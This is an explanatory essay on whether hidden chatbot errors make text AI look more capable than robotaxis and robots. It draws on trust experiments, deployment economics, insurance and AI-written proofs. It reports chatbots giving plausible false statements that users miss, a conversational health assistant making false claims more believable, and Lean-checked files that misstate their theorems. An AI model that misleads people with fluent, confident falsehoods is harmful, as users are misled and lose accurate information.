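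AI may also leave reviewers less time for each paper by increasing the number of submissions. Naito cites research in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. If V papers are submitted, a share e of them contain an error and reviewers catch a share d of those errors, then reviewers catch V × e × d errors and miss V × e × (1 − d). For example, if a conference receives 500 papers, 10% have an invented reference and reviewers catch 60% of these, they catch 30 and miss 20. If submissions double and the rushed reviewers catch only 40%, they catch 40 and miss 60.

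In the conference example, the organisers would see ten more errors than before, while the number they didn't see would triple. These numbers are invented, and Naito describes the underlying model of review capacity as a hypothesis. But Naito also cites a related study of patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

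## Do people judge an AI by the mistakes they see?

People largely do judge an AI by the mistakes they see. They tend to think less of it after noticing a mistake, but mostly not after missing one. Hidden errors can raise a system's perceived ability only if both patterns hold. The evidence is fairly good for text AI, though some of the effects are small, and much thinner for cars and robots.

### Losing confidence in an algorithm

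Much of the research on this subject goes back to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants chose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster, and their rewards depended on how well their choice predicted future outcomes. Those who had already seen the algorithm make predictions were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

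Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human when both made the same mistake. They called the resulting reluctance to use algorithms "algorithm aversion".

These experiments come close to testing the effect of hidden errors, because people who hadn't watched the algorithm thought better of it than people who had. But the people who watched also saw how often it was right, so the two groups differed in more than the number of errors they saw.

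Chatbots and driverless cars both run on algorithms, so algorithm aversion alone can't explain why chatbots might look better. It could help explain the difference if people see more of the cars' mistakes.

### Bidding for an AI that makes mistakes

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports a preregistered experiment that measured how visible errors affect what people will pay to use an AI tool. Each of 577 US adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail one, three or five times. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Participants who bid at least as much as a randomly drawn price paid that price and used the tool, so it made sense to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

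| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who saw more errors bid less, as the researchers had predicted, but the drop was small. The expected reward in the last column is the success rate multiplied by 50 cents. It falls by 20 cents between one failure and five, while the average bid fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the AI's. But even someone who expected half of their own instructions to fail should have bid 10 cents less.

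These bids give a rough idea of how much hidden errors could matter. Suppose a tool fails half the time but users notice only one failure in five. They will see about one failure in ten attempts, so they might bid 27 cents instead of 21. This assumes they count every failure they miss as a success, which the experiment couldn't test because participants saw every failure and then a summary of the results.

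The researchers had also predicted that failing at easy diagrams would discourage people more than failing at hard ones. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Easy failures did lower participants' opinion of how useful AI is in general slightly more than hard ones did. The researchers cite earlier work by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people judged a model less accurate if it failed at tasks described as easy.

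This matters for driverless cars because some of their best-known mistakes look easy to avoid. Most drivers would know not to drive past a rolling police roadblock. If such mistakes make people doubt the whole system, driverless cars could have a worse reputation than chatbots even if people noticed the same share of each system's errors. The bids give little support to this explanation, but the task was drawing diagrams, which is very different from driving and put nobody at risk.

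### Trust after a driverless car's error

In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman used simulated drives to study how people respond when a driverless car wrongly explains what it is doing or why. Kaufman asked people about their comfort, willingness to rely on the car, satisfaction with the explanations and confidence in the car's driving. The effect of an error on trust depended on the driving situation.

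How much an error damages trust therefore can't depend on its visibility alone. A passenger may notice the same wrong explanation as easily on an empty road as in a dangerous situation, but has more reason to worry when there is danger. Danger also complicates comparisons between chatbots and cars, because a car's errors tend to occur where someone could get hurt.

Kaufman's experiment tested errors in a car's explanations, not in its driving, so it doesn't show how much trust people lose after an illegal U-turn or a near miss.

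### When people miss the error

Two experiments described earlier suggest that errors people miss do little to reduce their trust. In the study by Park and colleagues, people who overlooked a planted error trusted the AI about as much as people who had read a sound explanation. Students in the study by Jones and colleagues grew wary of a bad adviser only when they learned the correct answers.

People can also enjoy a conversation full of errors. *WikiChat* (2023) had 40 people chat about a recent topic with either GPT-4 or the paper's own chatbot, which bases its answers on Wikipedia. Participants didn't know which one they were using. They rated each of five replies and could comment afterwards.

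Of the ten complaints GPT-4 received, six were about a lack of detail, two about the chatbot misunderstanding the user, and only two about wrong or outdated answers. Yet even the conversations that users praised contained many plausible false statements, which they hadn't noticed.

WikiChat drew no valid complaints about made-up information, but six people complained that it hadn't answered some requests directly. A cautious chatbot can look less capable than one that makes things up, because users can see when it fails to answer. The study was small, and recent events were an especially hard subject for GPT-4 in 2023, so the result is a poor guide to how often current chatbots are wrong. But it shows that users can judge a chatbot without noticing its false statements.

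People can notice some false answers without being told the truth. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers that were either genuine or contained a minor or major hallucination. On average, participants rated the genuine answers as the most truthful and those with major hallucinations as the least. Minor hallucinations lowered ratings less, perhaps because people missed more of them or because they noticed them and didn't mind.

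### Fluent answers and curt ones

A chatbot's pleasant style can make up for wrong answers. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

This result has two possible explanations. Users may have missed the errors and cared little about style, or they may have noticed some errors and rated the chatbot lower for them, but liked its style enough to make up for it. For example, if errors lowered the chatbot's rating by one point and eloquence raised it by one point, the two chatbots would get the same rating.

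Comparing an eloquent, correct chatbot with an eloquent, incorrect one would separate these explanations, because any drop in ratings for the incorrect one would show how much the errors hurt its reputation. The comparison with a curt chatbot can't show this because it changes both style and accuracy. It does show that a company could improve its chatbot's ratings without making its answers more accurate.

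### Giving people a way to check

An experiment at Penn State University tested more directly what happens when people discover an error. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes how 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got incorrect information back, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

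The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was and how easily people could check its answer. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked the answer against evidence, and clicking it was either required or optional. The rest had no way to check.

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The warning icon alone did not reduce their trust in the system. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button to check, and those people were also less likely to believe the false claims.

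This fits the idea that people judge an AI by the errors they discover. Everyone received false information, but only those who checked it trusted the system less. But people who choose to check may be more suspicious to begin with. Comparing people who had to click with people who had no button would avoid this problem, but McVerry doesn't report results for these two groups separately.

Nearly half of the participants checked the answer when they had the choice. Ordinary users may check less often, since the participants had the button in front of them and thought they were there to test the system.

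Another limitation of the study is that the assistant never gave anyone correct information, so the results can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones. The style may simply make every answer more believable. *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar's journal article on the experiment, reports that they preregistered it, which makes it less likely that they picked out a favourable result afterwards.

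A chatbot's style doesn't always affect how much people trust it. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) tested human-like language and expressions of uncertainty with 606 participants and found that neither significantly affected trust. The effect of style may depend on the subject or on how strongly the researchers vary it. The result is evidence against the idea that a friendly tone reliably increases trust, but it doesn't show that people distrust a chatbot for errors they don't notice.

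### Reasons to doubt the effect

People could allow for errors they don't see, much as Feinstein did for tax evasion that examiners missed. Hidden errors lead people to overrate an AI system only if they allow for too few of them.

The Penn State result suggests that many people adjust too little for errors they don't see, because a general warning that the information might be wrong didn't reduce their trust. Some people may adjust too much and distrust even a very accurate chatbot, which would then have a poor reputation even though its errors were hidden.

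People may also know that a tool makes mistakes and use it anyway. Participants who saw the diagram tool fail half the time still bid 21 cents for a chance at 50 cents, close to the 25 cents that chance was worth. Reeves reports that most users find unreliable AI answers good enough. A chatbot can be very popular without anyone overestimating it, so its number of users is weak evidence that people overestimate it because its errors are hidden.

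Earlier work cited in the paper on the diagram experiment suggests that being able to override an algorithm also affects how much people rely on it. A chatbot user can ignore a bad answer, but a passenger in a robotaxi can't take the wheel. Someone might trust the chatbot more for this reason, even if both systems made equally visible mistakes.

### Why safety data hasn't won over the public

Public trust in driverless cars hasn't kept up with Waymo's safety record. Part of the reason may be that crashes with injuries are so rare, with either human drivers or Waymo, that most passengers would learn very little from a lifetime of trips about which is safer. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in its areas have a crash with a reported injury about once every 265,000 miles, and its own cars have one about once every 1.5 million miles. Someone who travelled 10 miles a day would wait about 73 years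 on average for such a crash with human drivers, and about 410 years with Waymo.

People therefore have to rely on statistics or on what they hear from others, and the news mostly covers things that go wrong. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars did. These avoided crashes are the main evidence for the cars' safety, but they can't be filmed.

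News coverage can become more negative as self-driving cars get safer. If a company's cars drive ten times as far and have half as many crashes per mile, they will still have five times as many crashes in total. A reader who judges safety by the number of headlines will think the cars are becoming more dangerous.

A chatbot's helpful answers are easy to see, but many of its errors look just like them. With driverless cars, the failures stand out, and the benefit appears only in a comparison with human drivers. This difference would lead people to underrate driverless cars relative to chatbots even if they judged everything they saw fairly.

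Publishing better data might not fix this. In *Algorithm Aversion*, people became less willing to choose an algorithm after watching it perform, even when they saw it outperform a human. Those results concern forecasts, but a company that publishes its cars' crashes alongside their mileage may face a similar reaction, because people would learn about crashes they hadn't heard of as well as the cars' lower crash rate compared with human drivers.

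People also have good reasons to be cautious. Waymo's record isn't yet enough to establish the risk of death, and good evidence about Waymo is no particular reason to trust another company's car.

Trust also depends on the person. Kaufman used machine learning to predict young adults' trust in driverless cars from their personal traits, driving habits and views of the risks and benefits. A person who sees little benefit in a driverless car may not want to ride in one, even if it makes few mistakes.

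### Comparing text AI with physical AI

None of these experiments directly compares text AI with physical AI. Kaufman's experiment comes closest to combining the two, because it tested verbal errors by a car, but it had no chatbot for comparison. Comparing results across studies can't replace a direct comparison, because the tasks, risks and measures of trust all differ.

A direct test would need to make the two kinds of system equally accurate and their errors equally costly. For example, participants could watch a robot pack 40 orders or read 40 packing lists written by a language model. Each system would get the same 8 orders wrong, and each wrong order would cost the participant the same small sum at the end. Half the participants in each group would learn about all 8 errors as they happened, and the other half would learn about only 2. Everyone would then estimate how many of the next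 100 orders the system would get wrong, and earn more for a more accurate estimate.

| | Errors participants learn about | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot, visible errors** | 8 of 8 | 20% |
| **Robot, hidden errors** | 2 of 8 | 20% |
| **Language model, visible errors** | 8 of 8 | 20% |
| **Language model, hidden errors** | 2 of 8 | 20% |

If people judge only by the errors they see, they should estimate about 20 errors when all 8 are visible and about 5 when only 2 are, whichever system they watched. If they allow for errors they may have missed, their estimate when only 2 are visible should be closer to 20. If they expect more errors from the robot even when they saw the same number from both systems, visibility can't explain the whole difference in how people judge them.

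## Do visible errors slow deployment, or costly ones?

A company decides whether to launch an AI system based partly on what the system's mistakes will cost the company, whatever the public thinks of the system. Errors that nobody notices usually cost the company very little, so hidden errors should slow deployment less than visible ones that do the same harm. The evidence suggests that cost slows deployment more than visibility does. Visibility matters most when a company can leave other people to bear the losses from errors they never trace back to it.

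### What a company pays for its errors

Suppose an AI tool gets 1% of its answers wrong and each wrong answer causes a loss of $1,000. On average, society loses $10 each time someone uses it:

society's expected loss per use = e × L

The deployer, meaning the company that puts the tool to use, may pay only for errors that someone notices and traces to it:

deployer's expected loss per use = e × d × L

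If the company earns $2 per use, it will launch the tool when the errors are hidden but not when they are visible:

| | Hidden errors (d = 5%) | Visible errors (d = 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Society's expected loss per use** | $10 | $10 |
| **Deployer's expected loss per use** | $0.50 | $9.50 |
| **Deployer's earnings per use** | $2 | $2 |
| **Deployer's result** | $1.50 profit | $7.50 loss |

The two tools do the same harm. Unless users gain at least $8 more from each use than they pay, society would be better off without either.

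These figures are invented, but the model also shows when visibility makes no difference. With the same error rate and earnings, the company will launch both tools if each error costs less than about $210, and neither if each costs more than $4,000. Between those amounts, it will launch only the tool with hidden errors.

Visibility also affects how much a company spends on improving its product. Suppose it could halve the error rate for 30 cents per use, which would save society $5 per use. The company would save $4.75 if the errors were visible but only 25 cents if they were hidden, so it would make the improvement only if they were visible.

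The standard remedy among economists who study liability is to multiply the damages by 1/d, where d is the share of errors that victims trace. If they trace only one error in twenty, a court could charge the company $20,000 for each traced error, which would raise its expected loss to the full $10 per use. But the court would need to know d, which is hard to estimate because errors that nobody notices don't lead to lawsuits.

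Buyers could also refuse to buy a product because they suspect it has hidden errors. In a 1970 paper on used cars, the economist George Akerlof argued that buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, which drives the sellers of good cars out of the market. Some goods are hard to judge even after use, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. Economists call these credence goods, and a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar subject is much like one. Hidden errors therefore speed up deployment only if buyers don't worry about them, since wary buyers may prefer a product whose faults are easy to see.

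### The case that cost sets the pace

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly wherever its mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people based on predictions of their future, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most use simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They say safety is a major reason, because complex models are hard to test for every situation they will meet. Regulators often enforce this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

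They also argue that costly errors slow down development. The program AlphaZero learned chess in only hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. The process took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round of driving safe.

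One of their examples suggests that visibility matters too, because harmful errors can slow a launch only if someone expects them. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It predicted sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat it. Missing sepsis can be fatal, yet hospitals adopted the tool because the flaw hadn't shown up in the company's tests.

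Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI work from 2017 to 2022, also blames the serious consequences of failure for the long delay between demonstrations and products. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had taken a perfect ride in a Waymo around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. But a system that works 90% of the time has only its "first nine", and he says each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

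Karpathy's rule makes it possible to compare the effects of cost and visibility. In the model above, a company that earns $2 per use breaks even when its error rate is:

e = $2 ÷ (d × L)

| Loss per error | Highest error rate with hidden errors (d = 5%) | Highest error rate with visible errors (d = 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| **$1,000** | 4% | 0.21% |
| **$1 million** | 0.004% | 0.00021% |

Making the errors visible requires the company to cut its error rate by a factor of 19, or about 1.3 nines, which would take roughly two to three years at Tesla's pace. Raising the cost of an error from $1,000 to $1 million adds three nines, or five to seven and a half years. That cost can range from almost nothing to many millions of dollars, whereas d rarely varies that much, so differences in cost will usually have the larger effect.

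Karpathy thinks programmers of professional software should be about as careful as the developers of self-driving cars, because a mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. By this argument, casual coding projects should adopt AI sooner than banks do, even though both use the same models.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) also recommends limiting deployment according to the stakes. For accidental errors, it suggests avoiding situations with extreme stakes, checking that an AI's actions are safe before it takes them, and deploying in stages. But a staged launch works only if someone notices the errors in the early stages. A company that tests a tool with a 1% error rate on 1,000 uses should expect about ten errors. If d, the chance that an error is noticed, is 5%, there is a 61% chance that nobody will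 notice any of them, and the company may move on to a wider launch, whereas if d is 95%, someone will almost certainly notice at least one.

### Mistakes that a robot can correct

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of the robot software company Physical Intelligence, expects household robots to spread faster than driverless cars, which would be surprising if visible errors were the main obstacle. In Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a 2025 interview, he points out that nobody would leave a teenager to learn to drive alone, but many parents would let a child wash the dishes unsupervised. A driving mistake may injure someone the first time it happens, while most mistakes in housework can be put right, even if a dish sometimes breaks. A robot that corrects its mistake still finishes the job, and its developers gain data that can help it avoid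 the mistake next time.

The household mistakes in this argument are easy to see. Levine says a badly folded T-shirt is pretty obvious, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from an AI assistant might not know it's wrong. Visible errors could speed up deployment in the long run because developers can learn from them. Hidden errors may help a chatbot reach the market sooner but make it harder to improve.

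Levine's forecast hasn't been tested yet. In 2025 he hoped that robots would be doing useful work for real customers within one or two years, and his median estimate for a robot that could run a household by itself was five years. He also has a commercial interest in the forecast. He accepts that some tasks are dangerous to give to robots. A robot that spills hot oil can't undo the burn, so robots may be deployed later for cooking than for laundry.

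### When hidden errors hold a product back

Hidden errors can slow deployment if the company using the AI is held responsible for them. A bank that sends a regulator a wrong figure can't easily blame the software, so it has to pay someone to check the output. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much checking this might take.

Ahuja ran six document tasks from financial services, such as extracting a fund's terms or checking whether an account's balances add up, on four AI models. Each model worked in three ways, or configurations:

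- it just did the task;
- it also cited its sources, stated how confident it was in each answer and declined when the document gave no answer;
- it did all this and then reviewed its own work.

This gave 72 combinations of task, model and configuration, and each ran three times. To pass the demonstration standard, a combination had to get everything right once, on one case. The production standard required at least 99% accuracy across all cases and runs, the same output each time, genuine citations, and confidence ratings that helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Fifty-seven combinations passed the demonstration standard and 32 passed the production standard.

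A single demonstration hides errors because it gives them few chances to occur. A tool that is right 90% of the time will usually pass a one-case test. One of the models was right only about 32% of the time on the account-balance task. It did no better than chance at saying whether the balances added up, and was right much less often about the size of the discrepancy. But a manager who saw it answer one yes-or-no question could easily have seen it succeed.

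The checking burden depended heavily on whether the tool gave reviewers any idea of where to look. Ahuja estimated what share of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%:

| Configuration | Accuracy | Share to review | Cases where errors stayed within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task only** | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| **Sources and confidence** | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
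| **Sources, confidence and self-review** | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The tools that cited sources and stated their confidence were slightly less accurate, but they needed half as much checking. That saving could decide whether a firm uses them. If an output is worth $2 to the firm and takes $3 of someone's time to check, reviewing every output loses $1 per output. Reviewing 49% of outputs costs an average of $1.47 per output and leaves a gain of 53 cents, before subtracting the cost of undetected errors.

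Ahuja suggests that the burden of checking may hold back deployment more than the frequency of errors does. The results only partly support this. Of the 25 combinations that passed the demonstration but failed the production standard, 22 failed on accuracy and none failed solely because of uninformative confidence ratings, so more accurate models would still have helped most of them.

Ahuja, the study's only author, set the standards from a practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. A lower accuracy threshold would have let more combinations pass. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are tidier than real ones, so the tools might do worse in practice. One answer key was wrong at first, and two models lost marks for correct answers until Ahuja noticed an implausible result.

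Even so, the study helps explain how hidden errors can have opposite effects. They make a pilot look good, which encourages a company to try the product. But if the company is responsible for every mistake, they then make the product expensive to use, because the company has to check its output. A person who asks a chatbot for a film recommendation doesn't have that responsibility and can skip the checking.

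### Cruise and the lawyers

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

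In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm over citations that ChatGPT had invented, and OpenAI went on offering ChatGPT. In later cases, courts have also mostly penalised the people who filed the invented citations.

It's tempting to put this contrast down to visibility, but invented citations are also visible once a court has written about them. One difference is severity, because the pedestrian suffered serious injuries. Another is who is responsible. A robotaxi company is in effect the driver, while a lawyer who signs a brief vouches for everything in it. The model needs another term for this, the share of noticed losses that the company has to pay (s):

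deployer's expected loss per use = e × d × s × L

If the lawyers pay for every invented citation, s is zero for the chatbot's developer, so its expected loss is also zero, no matter how many of the errors courts discover. Visible errors slow a company down only if they force it to pay damages or make it lose customers or permits.

Cruise's losses after one crash were far greater than the damage from the crash itself. Its cars all ran similar software, so a fault in one was a reason to doubt the rest, and the regulator could stop them all at once. ChatGPT didn't need a licence to write legal briefs, so there was none for an authority to suspend.

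The suspension was also partly about concealment. The department said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and hadn't initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise disputed this. We therefore can't tell from this case how regulators would have responded to the same crash if the company had been open from the start. The case does show that hiding an error can harm a company if the regulator later finds out.

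### What insurers will cover

Insurers have an unusually direct interest in the cost of errors because they lose money if they underestimate it. To set a price, they need to know how often claims occur and how much each one costs, and car crashes produce plenty of this information. According to Waymo (2024), the claims study that found 88% fewer property-damage claims for Waymo's cars compared them with a human baseline built from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

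Some insurers now treat automated driving as a risk they can price. Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when Full Self-Driving is on, and Allianz Partners will insure Waymo's launches in London and Munich (PYMNTS, 2026, *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*). A person has to supervise Tesla's system, so the Lemonade discount is not evidence about driverless cars. The Chinese robotaxi company WeRide has signed up Allianz Insurance Singapore and Ping An as the first partners in its insurance programme (Leggett, 2026, *WeRide unveils insurance partnership for autonomous vehicles*).

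Insurers are also starting to cover robots. PYMNTS reports that the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido planned to start selling insurance for AI robots in November 2026, at premiums about 20% higher than for conventional industrial cover. The policy pays for repairs, injuries, property damage, and replacement workers while the robot is out of action. China's CPIC insures humanoid robots by the day, week or month.

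Many insurers have instead moved to exclude generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published forms that exclude it from business policies. The broadest form removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI, as Rosanes explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026). If a builder uses a chatbot for one estimate and that estimate contributes to an accident, the insurer may refuse to pay, even if people did the rest of the work.

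Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 2,369 state filings (not policies) for these exclusions in force across the US by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier. By April, large insurers including Chubb, Travelers and AIG had filed to use the standard forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026).

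Hidden errors are a plausible reason for the difference. An insurer can count damaged cars, but it can't easily tell how often a chatbot's bad advice contributed to a loss. Other possible reasons are that generative AI is newer, that businesses use it for almost everything, and that a fault in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Many states also require driverless cars to carry insurance, which creates a market for it. According to PYMNTS, 38 states have liability rules for these cars, with minimum cover ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California.

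Not all insurers are satisfied with the data on cars, either. Washington reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026) that NAMIC, a US insurance trade association, says its members need credible figures on how often automated cars crash, why they crash, and what repairs cost before they can price miles driven by automated systems differently from miles driven by people.

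The exclusions don't seem to have slowed the use of AI much so far. Rosanes cites a survey in which 38% of contractors said AI was having a measurable effect on their business, up from 17% in 2025. Losing cover should in principle make a business more careful, because it now bears the loss itself, but only if it has noticed the exclusion in its policy.

### How fast each technology has spread

Chatbots have spread far more widely than robotaxis. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By December, ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which is based on a Bloomberg report.

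Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, its busiest month there so far (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then, it had opened its service to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates put its fleet at 3,600 cars or more (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Hyundai-backed Motional, a competitor, began commercial driverless rides in Las Vegas on 2 December (Roy and Sriram, 2026, *Hyundai-Backed Driverless Robotaxis Launch on Uber in Las Vegas*).

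The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. Most repeat set movements in places designed around them, unlike the household robots Levine has in mind. But factory robots show that companies will buy millions of machines whose errors are easy to see, provided the errors are rare and someone can contain the damage.

User counts may overstate how established chatbots are, since someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who uses a chatbot all day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but people may still try a product long before they rely on it.

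Hardware explains much of why robotaxis have spread more slowly than chatbots. Waymo's California figures imply up to about 24 rides per car per day. At that rate, giving 1.2 billion people one ride a week would take about 7 million cars. If each cost $100,000, the fleet would cost about $700 billion, even if the cars never made a mistake. Patel argued to Karpathy that running another copy of a language model costs much less than building another car. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. He also thought Waymo had so few cars mainly because they weren't yet economical.

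Distribution and regulation favour chatbots as well. A developer can offer a new chatbot to most of the world in a day, and in most places it doesn't need a permit. A robotaxi company has to get permission, map the streets, find depots and hire people to clean and charge the cars, then do much of this again in the next city. Regulation depends partly on the errors themselves, because lawmakers write stricter rules for products that can kill people, and perhaps also for products whose failures they have seen on the news.

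Different kinds of text AI run on similar hardware and reach users over the internet, so comparing them removes most of these differences. AI coding tools and AI medical scribes have both spread quickly. The spread of coding tools suggests that visible errors do little to slow deployment when they have minor consequences. Hidden errors may also do little to slow it, even when they could have serious consequences, as the spread of scribes suggests. However, scribes also save doctors time, and a doctor who signs the note takes on much of the responsibility for it.

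## How much of text AI's lead is real?

At least part of text AI's lead over physical AI is real. Some of its most impressive results are in mathematics and software, where errors are very hard to miss because a computer can check the answer. If hidden errors were the main reason text AI looks capable, it would look weakest in this kind of work. The lead is much harder to confirm in work that no computer can check, such as advice or news summaries.

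### Mathematics that a computer can check

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program rejects it if any step is invalid.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, along with a version checked in Lean. The conjecture is about polyhedra, which are flat-sided shapes like a cube, but in any number of dimensions. On a cube, you can get from any corner to any other by following at most three edges. The conjecture was that, for every polyhedron, the number of edges needed is at most some polynomial (a formula such as n² or n³) in the number of sides and dimensions. OpenAI's model constructed polyhedra for which the number needed grows faster than any polynomial.

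Experts had been stuck on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture for years. The mathematician Gil Kalai ran an open online project on it in 2010. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) says that OpenAI's papers settled both the conjecture and the subject of a second project, which began in 2015. Another specialist, Huiberts, writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that they had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. Huiberts thinks the result has little practical relevance, but people's failure to spot errors can't explain the result.

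The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the conjecture in November 2026 with the company's AI model Claude, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Yet Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, is more confident in it than in any other proof he has seen.

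These results show what text AI can do, but not how reliably. The public sees only the proofs that passed, much as viewers of an edited robot video see only the successful takes. But failed proofs do little harm because the proof assistant rejects them, whereas a self-driving car can't discard its bad attempts. A model that finds a valid proof in only 1% of independent attempts has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts.

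### What the proof assistant doesn't check

The proof assistant Lean checks the theorem in the file, which may not be the theorem in the paper. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. About 290 of the accompanying files were machine-checked, and Novaknown reports that about 38 of those (13%) didn't state the theorem their paper claimed. Lean accepts such a file because the proof is valid for the statement it contains, so someone has to compare that statement with the paper.

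The Riemann proof avoids this problem. Lean's shared library already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude didn't have to write their own.

A check may also cover only part of a result. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spheres. Lean accepted a proof that one "exotic" sphere exists, which is enough to disprove a famous conjecture. But GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also claim there are infinitely many, which that proof does not establish.

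Many of the October manuscripts had no machine-checked proof. OpenAI warned in its own notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is an observed error rate of 0.4%, but the true rate could be much higher because nobody could have read them all carefully in a day.

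### Software tests and proofs

Software developers usually check code by running tests. A test gives the program an input and compares the result with the right answer, so some errors show up within seconds. But tests cover only the inputs that someone chose, and even a four-byte input, enough for a four-letter word, has about 4.3 billion possible values.

A formal proof can cover every input up to a set size. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs use. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

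EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that these proofs are also limited to 239 test programs built from the libraries, to inputs under 64 MB, and to a mathematical model of the computer. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing or making a memory error, but they could still give wrong answers. For example, a calendar program could put Easter on the wrong Sunday.

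*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should say which properties of a piece of software have been proved, rather than call it "formally verified". The proof needs no outside review, but the definitions, the model of the computer and the program that checks the proof do. Keles notes that even CompCert and seL4, two well-known verified systems, had bugs after extensive peer review. Some parts of a program, such as the user interface, depend on taste and have no single definition of correctness.

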